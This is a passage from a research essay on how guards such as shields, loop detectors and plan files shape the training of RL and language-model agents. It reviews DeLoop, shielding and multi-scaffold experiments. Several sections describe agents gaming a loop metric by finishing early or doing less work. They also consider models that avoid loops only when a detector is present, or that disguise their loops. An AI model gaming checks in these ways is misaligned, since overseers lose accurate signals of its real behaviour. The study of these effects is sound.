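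The result probably depends on which action the training code credits with the reward. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes two options for controllers whose actions pass through a safety filter. An on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's own behaviour, must record the action the agent proposed, so the agent learns as if the filter were part of the world. An off-policy algorithm, which can also learn from other behaviour, can instead record the filter's safe action and learn from the filter as an expert. For agents behind a guard, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the value estimator on the action that took place.

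A language model's training usually resembles the on-policy case. Suppose the model writes a repeated search, the scaffold blocks it and supplies the earlier result, and the agent finishes the task. Training then raises the probability of the text the model wrote, including the repeated search. The scaffold has become part of the environment, as the gradient calculation assumes. If this is right, a rescue by the scaffold can weaken the training pressure on a language model.

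### Agents trained behind a shield

Experiments with game-playing agents show what can happen when a guard that was present in training is removed. The guard, called a shield, is a program that blocks actions it calculates to be too dangerous. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, used a two-player version of Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own color first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, the shield estimated each available path's risk of collision within a limited number of moves and blocked the risky paths.

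Könighofer and colleagues trained four versions of a neural network with a form of Q-learning. One trained without a shield, and another with a strict shield, which blocked a path if the risk was above 1%. The other two trained with shields that also penalized the agent 100 points for each blocked action. One of these shields was strict, and the other blocked a path only if the risk was above 50%. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

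| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed about equally well. With it off, the agent trained without a shield won 43 fewer times, and the agent trained behind the strict shield won 208 fewer times. The reward for these agents encouraged risk-taking, but a more cautious agent showed the same general pattern.

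Könighofer and colleagues give an explanation close to the argument about loops. An agent without a shield learns that an action is dangerous by crashing and losing points. Behind a shield it never crashes, so a dangerous action can look as good as a safe one and end up in the final policy. This also fits Langlois and Everitt's theory that Q-learning can ignore a guard only if the agent sometimes experiences the forbidden actions, which this shield prevented.

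The penalties helped but didn't eliminate the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early to be clear. The shield penalized a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later, while an agent without a shield got its penalty when it crashed. A repeated call is already useless when the agent makes it, so a loop is easier to identify, and a model may learn more from a penalty for looping than the snake did from these penalties.

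### Withdrawing the shield gradually

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proposed fading the shield out during training. The shield always applies at first, then applies with a probability that falls step by step to zero, so the agent begins to experience the penalties for unsafe actions while it still has some protection.

They tested this with REINFORCE on six grid tasks in which the agent couldn't see the whole situation, such as crossing a maze of traps or avoiding patrolling robots. In the versions that lost their shield, they began removing it after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes. The table shows the number of episodes in which the agent broke a safety rule, averaged over the six tasks.

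| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

The gradual method almost eliminated violations. Agents that lost the shield suddenly also ended up safer than those that never had one, which goes against the Snake experiment. There are two likely reasons. Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the shield was gone, so the agents could correct mistakes the shield had hidden. The tasks also gave rewards so rarely that agents without a shield often learned little. In one task, an agent acting at random reached its goal about 1% of the time. The shield kept episodes going long enough for the agent to find the goal and learn a safe route.

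Only 27 violations occurred while the gradually withdrawn shield was still in use or soon after it was gone, so the agents had very few penalties to learn from. Much of their safety probably came from repeating routes they had already found rewarding behind the shield. A guard can therefore remove the penalty for bad actions and still teach good ones by making good episodes more common.

A developer could withdraw a loop detector in the same way, by switching it off in a growing share of training episodes. In the gradient calculation, if the detector fully rescues the agent in half the episodes, half the original gap remains and the gradient is −0.021. This assumes that the model can't recognize which episodes have the detector. If the instructions mention the detector, the model could learn to avoid loops only when it is off.

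### Newer results on shields and filters

Later research supports the concern about removal but doesn't repeat the Snake comparison. *Safety Filtering While Training* notes that an agent can grow dependent on a filter and perform badly without it. The paper treats this dependence as harmless if the filter stays on after training.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of shield. A pre-shield removes dangerous actions before the agent chooses. A post-shield replaces a dangerous action after the agent has chosen it, which can bias what the agent learns. The duplicate blocker is closer to a post-shield, since the scaffold substitutes an old result after the model writes the call.

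Their experiments also show that an agent may fail to learn caution even when nothing protects it. In one environment, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second environment, the agent without a shield never learned to avoid a pursuer effectively. So a scaffold can remove training pressure that would have been too weak to change the model's behaviour. This is especially plausible for loops, which usually lower an agent's reward far less than falling into lava does.

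The clearest result in favor of permanent guards comes from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), which considers a filter that prevents every safety violation and otherwise restricts the agent as little as possible. The paper proves that an agent that trains behind this filter and keeps it afterwards can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety rules in mind. The proof assumes that the environment and the filter stay the same.

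If a developer never changes the scaffold, weaker training pressure on the model doesn't necessarily make its work worse. The weaker pressure matters if someone later runs the model with a different scaffold, as researchers have done in experiments on coding agents, or if the aim was to make the model itself coherent.

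## The case that a repetition detector can strengthen the training pressure

A repetition detector can also increase the training pressure against loops if a developer uses its flags as training labels. A reward for finishing the task applies to every action in an episode, whereas a flag identifies the action that wasted a step. The developer can produce these labels from the episode's log alone, without a known correct answer or a human judge.

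### How DeLoop turns loops into training examples

DeLoop, the training method that Chen and colleagues developed, starts from ordinary episodes in which nothing stops the agent from looping. A program then searches each log for looping actions and builds a pair of actions from each one:

- The rejected action is the looping action.
- The preferred action is the first later one in the same episode that is neither a looping action nor the same call.
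- Both actions share one prompt, which is the history the agent saw just before it looped.

For example, with the agent that kept searching for the same unvisited server, the rejected action is the repeated search, and the preferred action is the call that finally marked the server as visited.

The program makes a pair only if the agent gets out of the loop. The episode doesn't have to succeed, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed episodes. The preferred action only has to break the loop, so it can be a premature final answer.

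Some run-time controls therefore fit this method better than others. A scaffold that refuses repeated calls could still log each attempt as a rejected action, but one that ends the episode at the first repeat would leave no later action to mark as preferred.

The model then trains on the pairs through direct preference optimization, or DPO, which minimizes this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

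- x is the history before the loop.
- y⁺ is the preferred action and y⁻ is the looping action.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to action y after history x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model.
- β sets how much a change in these probabilities counts. Chen and colleagues used 0.05.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

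At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If training makes the preferred action 1.5 times as likely as before and the looping action a tenth as likely, the bracket becomes 0.05 × (0.405 + 2.303), or about 0.135, and the loss falls to 0.628.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall even if the preferred action becomes less likely. This happened in one of Chen and colleagues' runs, where the model mostly learned what to avoid. The average log-probability fell from −44.0 to −51.1 for the preferred actions and from −40.6 to −132.6 for the looping actions.

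### How much looping the training removes

Chen and colleagues trained five models this way, each on pairs from its own episodes, and tested them on CodeGym with a scaffold that summarized the history.

| Model | Loop rate, before and after | Steps per task, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.00 → 4.67 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.28 → 8.18 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
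| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.54 → 8.82 | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 19.15 → 14.95 | 49.7% → 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.51 → 5.72 | 17.8% → 19.4% |

The drop in looping is far too large to be chance. The gains in success are less certain, because a difference of a few points on 300 tasks can be luck. However, three of the models gained between five and seven points.

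Training with the flag also reduced looping more than training with task outcomes did. With 8,000 examples each, Qwen3-8B's loop rate was 34.7% after training on pairs ranked by task outcome and 6.1% after training on DeLoop's pairs.

Both actions in the pair help reduce looping. When the model only imitated the preferred actions, it still looped in 37.7% of episodes. When Chen and colleagues kept the looping actions but replaced each preferred action with a random one from the agent's history, the rate was 41.9%. After training on pairs of random later actions from the same episodes, without loop labels, the model looped in 69.5% of episodes on a separate set of tasks, slightly above the untrained model's 66.1%.

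### Penalizing the step or the whole episode

The label works best when the training code attaches it to the step where the loop occurred. Chen and colleagues trained two more copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts. The copy penalized at every looping action ended with a loop rate of 15.0%, compared with 47.3% for the copy that received one loop-based reward per episode.

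The timing of a penalty affects which actions training discourages. For example, a model might make two attempts of ten actions each, with a single repeated search in one of them. If an attempt with a loop scores −1 and any other scores 0, the average is −0.5. Training against that average makes all ten actions in the attempt with the loop less likely, including nine useful ones, and all ten in the other attempt more likely. Over many attempts the errors tend to cancel, but the signal is noisy. A penalty at the step itself makes only the repeated search less likely.

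The training signal gets noisier as tasks get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. Zhang also describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained with one reward per episode settle into repetitive behaviour because the reward doesn't distinguish productive actions from redundant ones. So a reward for success may fail to remove loops even when no scaffold interrupts them.

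*ProCAP* (2026) points out that a group of attempts can also produce no signal, because when every attempt has the same outcome, none is above or below average. Rewarding every step doesn't solve this by itself. Chen and colleagues rewarded another copy for matching a known correct action at each step, but the rewards differed within only 2.7% of groups, and the loop rate stayed at 52.7%.

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combined a loop penalty with a reward for success in reinforcement learning, which none of these runs did. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the household tasks in ALFWorld and penalized every step whose observation had already appeared in the episode. Each penalty was one fortieth of the reward for success, so forty duplicate observations cancelled the reward for one success.

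Two of their agents differed in training only by this penalty. After 100 training steps, 61.8% of the observations in unfamiliar rooms were duplicates for the agent without the penalty, compared with 36.6% for the agent with it. The agent with the penalty also found the object it needed in more episodes (85.9% compared with 64.8%) and completed considerably more tasks. This is the most direct evidence that a repetition signal adds training pressure that the reward for success does not provide.

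Dupty and colleagues compare only the observations, so their rule covers more than looping actions as defined. If every failed action returns the same error message, the rule penalizes the second failure even when the agent tried something different. The model therefore learns to avoid impossible actions in general.

Their penalty had less effect in WebShop, a simulated online shop, than in ALFWorld. In WebShop, the fully trained agent repeated an action or observation in 40.8% of steps, compared with 43.3% for an agent trained with another algorithm and no penalty. In ALFWorld, the figures were 11.5% and 45.3%.

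### Transfer to other tasks and scaffolds

A model trained on loops from one environment also loops less in others. Chen and colleagues added 4,635 pairs from household and terminal tasks to the CodeGym pairs and trained Qwen3-8B on the mixture. On CodeGym, this model solved 30.3% of tasks and had a loop rate of 10.1%. They then ran it in four more environments, each with its own way of detecting loops.

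| Environment | Loop rate, before and after | Success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

The training mixture included other games from the first two environments but nothing from AppWorld or ScienceWorld, where success fell. Qwen3-8B rarely solves tasks in those two anyway, so the drops may be due to chance, but they don't show that looping less helps there.

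The clearest transfer was to BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 web research questions. The mixed training reduced the loop rate from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy, and training on CodeGym pairs alone reduced it to 6.4%.

The training also works with outside records of past actions. Chen and colleagues tried the model from the mixed training with seven kinds of summary and memory, and it looped less with all of them. With the action ledger, its loop rate fell from 62.7% to 11.3% and its success rate rose from 23.3% to 29.0%. But the ledger seems to have contributed little, since the same trained model did about as well with an ordinary summary.

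Other kinds of support did help. The model from the mixed training solved 36.2% of tasks when given its full history, compared with 30.3% when given a summary. Adding a duplicate blocker to the model trained on CodeGym pairs alone reduced the share of episodes that executed a looping action from 6.1% to 1.3%.

### Stopping early to avoid repeating

An agent can avoid repeating itself by doing very little. When Chen and colleagues changed the training settings for Qwen3-8B, some versions did this.

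| Training | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Standard settings | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |
| Two passes over the pairs | 1.7% | 25.3% | 2.85 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.7% | 19.3% | 1.60 |
| β of 0.01 | 17.3% | 16.3% | 2.06 |

With the higher learning rate, the agent averaged 1.6 steps before finishing. The first action of an episode can never be a looping action, so an agent that finishes this quickly has almost no opportunity to loop and would rank best in the table on loop rate alone.

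Chen and colleagues prove that an agent can sometimes reduce its loops only by taking fewer working actions. After the scaffold summarizes the history, the agent may be unable to tell whether it has already taken an action. Let δ be the lowest probability, over the situations that arise, that its next working action is a loop. If the agent takes W working actions, it can expect at least δ × W loops. To keep the expected number of loops at or below ε, it can therefore take at most ε/δ working actions on average.

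If δ is 0.25 and ε is 0.1, for example, the agent can take an average of only 0.4 working actions after the first summary. If it learns to recognize repeats well enough to bring δ down to 0.02, it can take an average of five. Training can reduce loops by making the agent recognize repeats better or by making it do less work, and the loop rate doesn't distinguish the two.

With the standard settings, training seems to have made the model both less likely to loop and more likely to end the task. Chen and colleagues froze 250 episodes at a point where the agent was about to loop and had the untrained and trained models each choose one action. Looping actions fell from 15.6% of choices before training to 6.0% after, while calls that ended the task rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. The second change is about twice as large as the first, so the trained model also gave final answers in cases where the untrained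 one would have done something other than loop.

But early stopping doesn't explain the whole reduction in looping. In episodes that lasted long enough, looping actions made up 32.8% of steps 10 to 14 before training and 7.0% after it. On the 164 tasks where the trained model stopped earliest, within four steps on average, it solved 30.1% of runs and averaged 2.7 steps per run. The untrained model solved the same share but averaged 13.0 steps. About 70% of these runs failed with either model, so much of the reduction in steps came from failing sooner.

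### Rewards that make quitting less attractive

Other methods penalize redundant calls but tie the penalty to the quality of the work. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) subtracts a penalty for repeated calls from a reward for gathering all the information the task needs. An agent that stops after one call avoids the penalty but loses most of the reward. *StepSearch* (2025) penalizes each search by the share of its results that the agent has already retrieved. If a search returns five documents and the agent has already retrieved two of them, the penalty is 0.4.

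Some methods apply the penalty only after certain outcomes. In *SAAS* (2026), unnecessary searches lower the reward only if the final answer is fully correct. *Deep But Reliable* (2025) penalizes redundancy only when the answer is wrong and the agent made more than one tool call.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, give correct answers a bonus proportional to the share of searches that are distinct. If an agent runs five searches and two are near-copies of the others, it gets three fifths of the bonus. Repeats made up 22.3% of the agent's searches without the bonus and 4.9% with it. Adding the bonus to their basic training raised the share of exactly correct answers from 37.1% to 39.0%.

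Qi and colleagues limit the bonus to correct answers so that an agent can't earn it just by varying its searches. The limit also prevents a quick wrong answer from scoring well. But the bonus then adds no pressure against loops in failed episodes, where DeLoop got most of its examples.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, address quitting more directly. Before training, a judge model estimates how many calls each task needs and lists the evidence the agent should find. The cost of an episode is

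u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + share of evidence not found

A repeated call therefore counts twice. With a budget of five, an agent that makes six calls, two of them repeats, and finds all the evidence has a cost of 8/5, or 1.6. An agent that makes no calls and finds nothing has a cost of 1, the same as one that uses its whole budget well, so guessing earns no credit for efficiency even when the guess is right.

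Ye and colleagues compared this with OTC-PO, an earlier method that measures efficiency against the shortest correct attempt in each group. When they trained a 27-billion-parameter model with OTC-PO, its tool use fell to 0.01 calls per attempt. When they trained the same model with their own reward, it made about half as many calls as before training and solved more of the GAIA questions (57.4% against 51.3%).

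Even this reward removed some useful calls. A judge model classified 58% of the calls that Ye and colleagues eliminated from a 9-billion-parameter model as repeats and 21% as necessary. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that usually need only two facts, this smaller model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2%. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) adds that strong penalties early in training can lead a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

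### What the model learned

Qwen3-8B apparently didn't learn to disguise its loops, since Chen and colleagues found that near-duplicate calls fell from 34.3% of actions to 19.0%. But DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives a model little chance to discover disguises, because it never scores the model's new behaviour. A penalty during reinforcement learning would be a harder test.

The model did lose some useful repeats, such as running a test again after an edit. Repeated calls that returned something new fell from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%. Because episodes also became shorter, the number of these calls per task fell from about 1.6 to 0.3. Looping actions fell much further, from about 3.7 per task to 0.1, so the training mainly reduced loops.

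Chen and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to use its history. They took 150 points where the untrained agent had looped, rewrote the context, and measured how often each model then chose the action in question.

| What the context contains | Untrained | CodeGym pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The history before the agent first ran the action | 73.7% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| The same, with a note that the agent proposed the action but didn't run it | 73.9% | 41.0% | 24.4% |
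| The full history, with the record of the action | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| The full history, with the record deleted | 53.3% | 20.7% | 23.9% |

Training made repeated actions less common when the model had a record of its history, as we would expect if it had learned to use that record better. But training also cut repeats by more than half when the record was removed. The model must therefore have learned, in part, to generally avoid the kinds of action that tend to become loops.

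None of this trains an agent to have coherent preferences. DeLoop compares two actions at one moment, not whole plans or designs. It would also produce no label for the agent that returned its timeout to 30 seconds through three different edits. A developer could instead label returns to an earlier state of the project, but would have to exclude the justified ones.

The row with the proposed action also suggests a problem for scaffolds that use plans. The agent had never run that action, so choosing it would not have been a repeat. Even so, the model from the mixed training chose it less than half as often with the note as without it, while the note barely affected the untrained model. A plan file lists actions the agent has proposed but not yet carried out, so a model trained this way might be less inclined to follow one, though Chen and colleagues didn't test plan files.

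## The case that training with stable plans makes models rely on them

An agent that has an accurate plan file in every training episode can succeed by reading the file and following it. Training rewards this habit, so the model may never learn to stay on task without the file. An agent that relies on it in this way may start to drift if someone later removes the file or leaves an outdated one in place.

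On this view, even strong training pressure that changes the model a great deal may teach it a skill that works only in one scaffold.

### How training turns a difference in value into a habit

Mu and colleagues derive how strongly training can fix such a habit. They consider reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the frozen original model. If the penalty has strength τ (tau), training tries to maximize

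sum of rewards − τ × sum of ln [Π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

Here Π(a|s) is the probability that the trained policy takes action a in situation s, and π_ref(a|s) is the probability that the reference policy does. The full version also gives later steps less weight.

The best policy, Π*, leaves nothing to gain from moving a little probability from one action to another. In any situation, the value of an action minus its penalty must therefore be the same for every action:

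Q*(s, a) − τ ln [Π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = the same number for every a

Q*(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts in the best way. Setting the expressions for actions a and b equal and rearranging gives

ln [Π*(a|s) / Π*(b|s)] = ln [π_ref(a|s) / π_ref(b|s)] + [Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)] / τ

So training shifts the log-odds between two actions by the difference in their values, divided by the strength of the penalty.

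Suppose following the plan is worth 0.6, improvising is worth 0.3, and the penalty strength τ is 0.1, as in Mu and colleagues' experiments. The log-odds of following the plan then rise by (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.1 = 3, which multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20. A model that was equally likely to do either before training would now follow the plan about 95% of the time, and one that favored improvising by four to one would now favor the plan by five to one. With half the penalty, the log-odds would rise by 6 and the odds would grow about 400-fold. Without any penalty, the best policy would always follow the plan.

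The values depend on the scaffold, because the scaffold affects what happens after each action. Following the plan is worth 0.6 only if the plan is good and the scaffold keeps it up to date.

The formula applies to each situation separately, and a plan file in the context is part of the situation. If the file is there in every training episode, the reward provides no direct information about what to do without it. The model's behaviour when the file is missing then depends on how its training generalizes. It might still stick to one course of action, behave as it did before training, or do worse. The derivation therefore explains how reliance could arise but doesn't predict that it will.

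### Why a reliable plan discourages checking

The same formula can be used to work out when a model would learn to question its plan. Suppose, as an invented example, that checking whether the plan still fits the project reduces reward by 0.02, but prevents a loss of 0.5 if the plan is wrong. The penalty strength is again 0.1.

| Share of training episodes with a wrong plan | Net value of checking | Effect on the odds of checking |
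|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.02 | Multiplied by 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.03 | Multiplied by 1.35 |
| 50% | 0.23 | Multiplied by 10 |

If the plan is always right during training, checking it takes effort without improving the result, so the model learns to check less often. A developer who wants stable training episodes may therefore remove the cases that would teach the model to notice a bad plan. Including some wrong plans makes the model check more often, but the effect is weak if few of the plans are wrong.

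### Preferences among actions

Mu and colleagues write that a trained policy carries the "preferences" of its scaffold. They use the word to mean relative tendencies to choose one action over another in a given situation, expressed as a score for each action. The score combines the action's value with its probability under the reference policy, so an action can score high just because it was already probable under that policy.

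These are not preferences among outcomes, and an agent can have them whether or not it is coherent. The scores are ordinary numbers, so the actions available in one situation can always be ranked without a cycle. But the agent with three designs can still go in circles, because each design it works on is a different situation with its own highest-scoring action.

The scores also don't identify what the agent is trying to achieve. Mu and colleagues prove that different rewards, combined with different reference policies or environments, can produce identical scores.

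### Separating the scaffold from the model

When an agent does worse without its plan file, the cause may be the lost information rather than a habit the model learned. Mu and colleagues separate these effects with a simple identity:

return = ceiling − mismatch

The ceiling is the highest return any policy could reach under the scaffold. The mismatch is how far this particular policy's return falls below that ceiling. Training under a fixed scaffold can change only the mismatch, while changing the scaffold can affect both.

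Suppose an agent with its plan file has a return of 0.75, which is a ceiling of 0.80 minus a mismatch of 0.05. Without the file, the ceiling falls to 0.65 because the file held decisions that the agent can't recover. The mismatch rises to 0.35, so the return falls to 0.30. The lower ceiling accounts for 0.15 of the 0.45 loss and would affect any model. The other 0.30 comes from the added mismatch, which could be due to reliance on the file. But a model that never trained with a plan file might also have a mismatch of 0.35, so a test for reliance needs that model as a comparison.

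Mu and colleagues measured both quantities exactly on three kinds of task from MiniWoB++, a collection of small web pages for testing agents. The agent had to tick the right checkboxes, match checkbox labels to synonyms, or click five numbered tiles in ascending order. The team trained Qwen3.5-2B under a plain scaffold, froze its weights, and then changed only how the scaffold presented the task.

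| Presentation | Situations where the favored action changed | Mismatch | Return | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0% | 0.015 | 0.423 | 85.0% |
| Information fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 0.484 | −0.046 | 19.2% |
| Action menu as a list | 9.2% | 0.023 | 0.415 | 86.0% |
| Action codes in reverse order | 30.0% | 0.130 | 0.308 | 68.2% |

A return can be negative because it includes the penalty. The ceiling is 0.438 in every row because the model always had the same information and available actions. Reversing the order of the fields therefore harmed performance only through the mismatch.

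By analogy, a model might learn to follow a plan only when it appears in a familiar place and format. A new file layout could then disrupt the agent even if every step were still correct.

Mu and colleagues tested whether training fits a model to a particular scaffold. They trained a separate copy of the model under each of six scaffolds, then tested every copy under all six. Under each scaffold, the copy trained under it came closest to the best policy. The scaffolds differed in features such as automatic checks, a verification tool and extra instructions, but none had a plan file.

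More training can remove the mismatch. One new scaffold let the agent make two clicks in a single decision. It raised the ceiling slightly, but the frozen model did worse because its mismatch rose about ten times as much as the ceiling did. After further training under the new scaffold, the model did better than before the change. Mu and colleagues tried nine scaffold changes that initially hurt the model but left it room to improve on its old return. After more training, the model gained from all seven that raised the ceiling and from neither of the two that lowered it. A model that relies on its scaffold can therefore adapt to a better one if it can be trained further.

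### Coding agents that change scaffolds

Coding agents also depend heavily on their scaffolds, although it is hard to tell how much of this comes from training. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on runs collected under four scaffolds (Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent). All their versions started from a copy already trained on example runs. They compared two ways of doing reinforcement learning, one that averaged rewards within each scaffold and one that averaged them across all four.

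On 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the first method raised the average success rate with the training scaffolds by 0.48 percentage points and the second by 0.77, though even the larger gain could be due to chance. On a fifth scaffold that was not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither statistically significant.

The choice of scaffold had a much larger effect. The average success rate across six versions of the model ranged from 2.14% under Aider to 9.27% under OpenHands, a spread of 7.13 points. Le and colleagues also compared how often the agent searched, edited, tested and so on, and found that changing the scaffold altered this mix at least 59 times as much as the reinforcement learning did.

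These results show that performance depends on the interface, but they don't isolate reliance on plans. Each scaffold has its own tools, feedback and rules, and no two differed only in whether they had a plan. Better tools raise the maximum performance of any model. One of the six versions was the original Qwen3-8B, so part of the spread may have existed before this training. Le and colleagues also didn't train a copy under just one scaffold, which would have shown whether training with a variety of scaffolds helps.

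*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compares trained models with untrained ones. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by two models trained on OpenHands runs and by the models they started from. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, while mini-swe-agent is a minimal scaffold without one.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
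|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Because the trained models' scores vary more between scaffolds, Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training on one scaffold makes a model depend on it. They suspect that the models learned the planning conventions of the scaffold they trained in. The Nebius model fits this explanation fairly well, since its gain over the original model is 24.5 points under OpenHands but only 6.4 under mini-swe-agent.

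The SWE-Lego model doesn't fit this pattern, because it gained 29.6 points under mini-swe-agent, more than under the scaffold it was trained in. It did worse than the original model only under OpenCode, where it wrote tool calls in a format the scaffold couldn't parse. This failure reflects a dependence on syntax and has little to do with planning.

Thangarajah and colleagues also asked the Nebius model and another trained model to write a plan before starting. This raised the models' scores under Claude Code and OpenCode by about two points, much less than the gaps between scaffolds. When they trained a model on 576 successful Claude Code runs that included plans, it improved under other scaffolds too. Training with a planning phase can therefore improve a model outside the scaffold it was trained in.

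### When a skill transfers to a new scaffold

An agent that fails under a new scaffold may still know how to do the task. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, distinguish knowing how to do a task from being able to operate the interface. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate successful runs by a larger model and tested it on tasks that need several rounds of function calls. The scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent had to write those calls.

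Training with one format sharply reduced performance with another. Training only on runs with native function calls raised the model's success rate with that format from 44.6% to 53.8%, but lowered its success rate with the JSON format from 33.5% to 0.1%. A model trained on three formats reached 60.2% with native calls and 50.2% with JSON. With a fourth format that neither model had trained on, the three-format model stayed close to the original model's 20.6%, while the native-only model fell to 2.5%.

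Lee and colleagues then taught the two abilities separately. In what they call rehearsal, the instructions give the correct operations, and the model only has to carry them out through the interface. They used native function calls as the target.

| Training | Success with native function calls |
|---|---|
| None | 44.6% |
| Task solutions in other formats | 8.5% |
| Rehearsal with native calls | 32.5% |
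| Both | 58.8% |

Either kind of training alone made the agent worse, but the two combined nearly matched the three-format model. The model that scored 8.5% must therefore have retained what it learned from the other formats. A model that fails without its plan file could likewise have learned to stay on task but be unable to do so in an unfamiliar setting. A short period of practice without the file might then fix the problem.

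The training method also matters. When Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a single scaffold, performance with other scaffolds didn't collapse. In one medical-records test, training raised success under the training scaffold from 36.1% to 59.8%, and success under three others stayed the same or improved. If this pattern also holds for plans, models that imitate recorded runs are more likely to come to rely on plans than models that learn from their own attempts.

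Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing plans because they varied the agent's workflow. The agent could work freely, write a plan first, or write a plan and check its progress every three steps. They also varied the instructions, the tools, the form of the results and how much history the agent could see. Each of these five features had three versions, which gave 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds.

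They trained Qwen3-4B on 18 of the scaffolds, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different features appeared exactly twice. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on a single scaffold each. They then tested all the copies on 18 scaffolds that none had trained on, and on Claude Code. The results are average scores over three sets of office, research and coding tasks.

| Training workflow | Training history | 18 unseen scaffolds | Claude Code |
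|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Complete | 31.06 | 28.57 |
| Free | Summarized, five recent turns kept | 33.52 | 33.11 |
| Plan first | Complete | 35.15 | 32.72 |
| Plan and regular checks | Summarized, three recent turns kept | 35.79 | 36.11 |
| All versions, 18 scaffolds | All versions | 40.86 | 37.22 |

Training across varied scaffolds helped most. In a similar test, a larger model scored 59.63 under the plain scaffold after this training, nearly the same as the 59.82 it scored after training in that scaffold alone.

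The four copies trained on a single scaffold provide only weak evidence against reliance. A third of the unseen scaffolds had no planning step, so strong reliance on plans should have lowered the scores of the two copies that always planned. Instead, those two scored highest of the four. The evidence is weak because the training scaffolds also differed in their instructions and tools, and Bai and colleagues don't report results separately for each workflow. The agents also wrote their own plans, which may build more skill than following a file that someone else prepared.

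A model can also become used to working without support. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the score of a lightly supported agent from −3.07 to 5.80, but the trained model didn't automatically make good use of reasoning or memory modules added later. Training with summaries of the history made memory modules more useful, which suggests that the model has to practise with this kind of support to benefit from it.

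### Missing steps and wrong plans

A model that has learned to follow plans may also follow a plan that is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this by altering SWE-agent's standard plan (find, reproduce, patch, validate). They used existing models without further training, so the results show habits from whatever training the models had already received.

Without a plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard steps, while the two DeepSeek models mostly found the code and patched it straight away. Liu and colleagues attribute these patterns to workflows learned in training. If they are right, a model can follow a learned routine without being given a written plan.

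An incomplete plan can lead a model to skip a useful step it would otherwise take. When the plan left out only the reproduction step, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug less consistently than when they had no plan. They apparently skipped the step because the plan omitted it, which is the kind of error to expect from models that rely too much on their plans.

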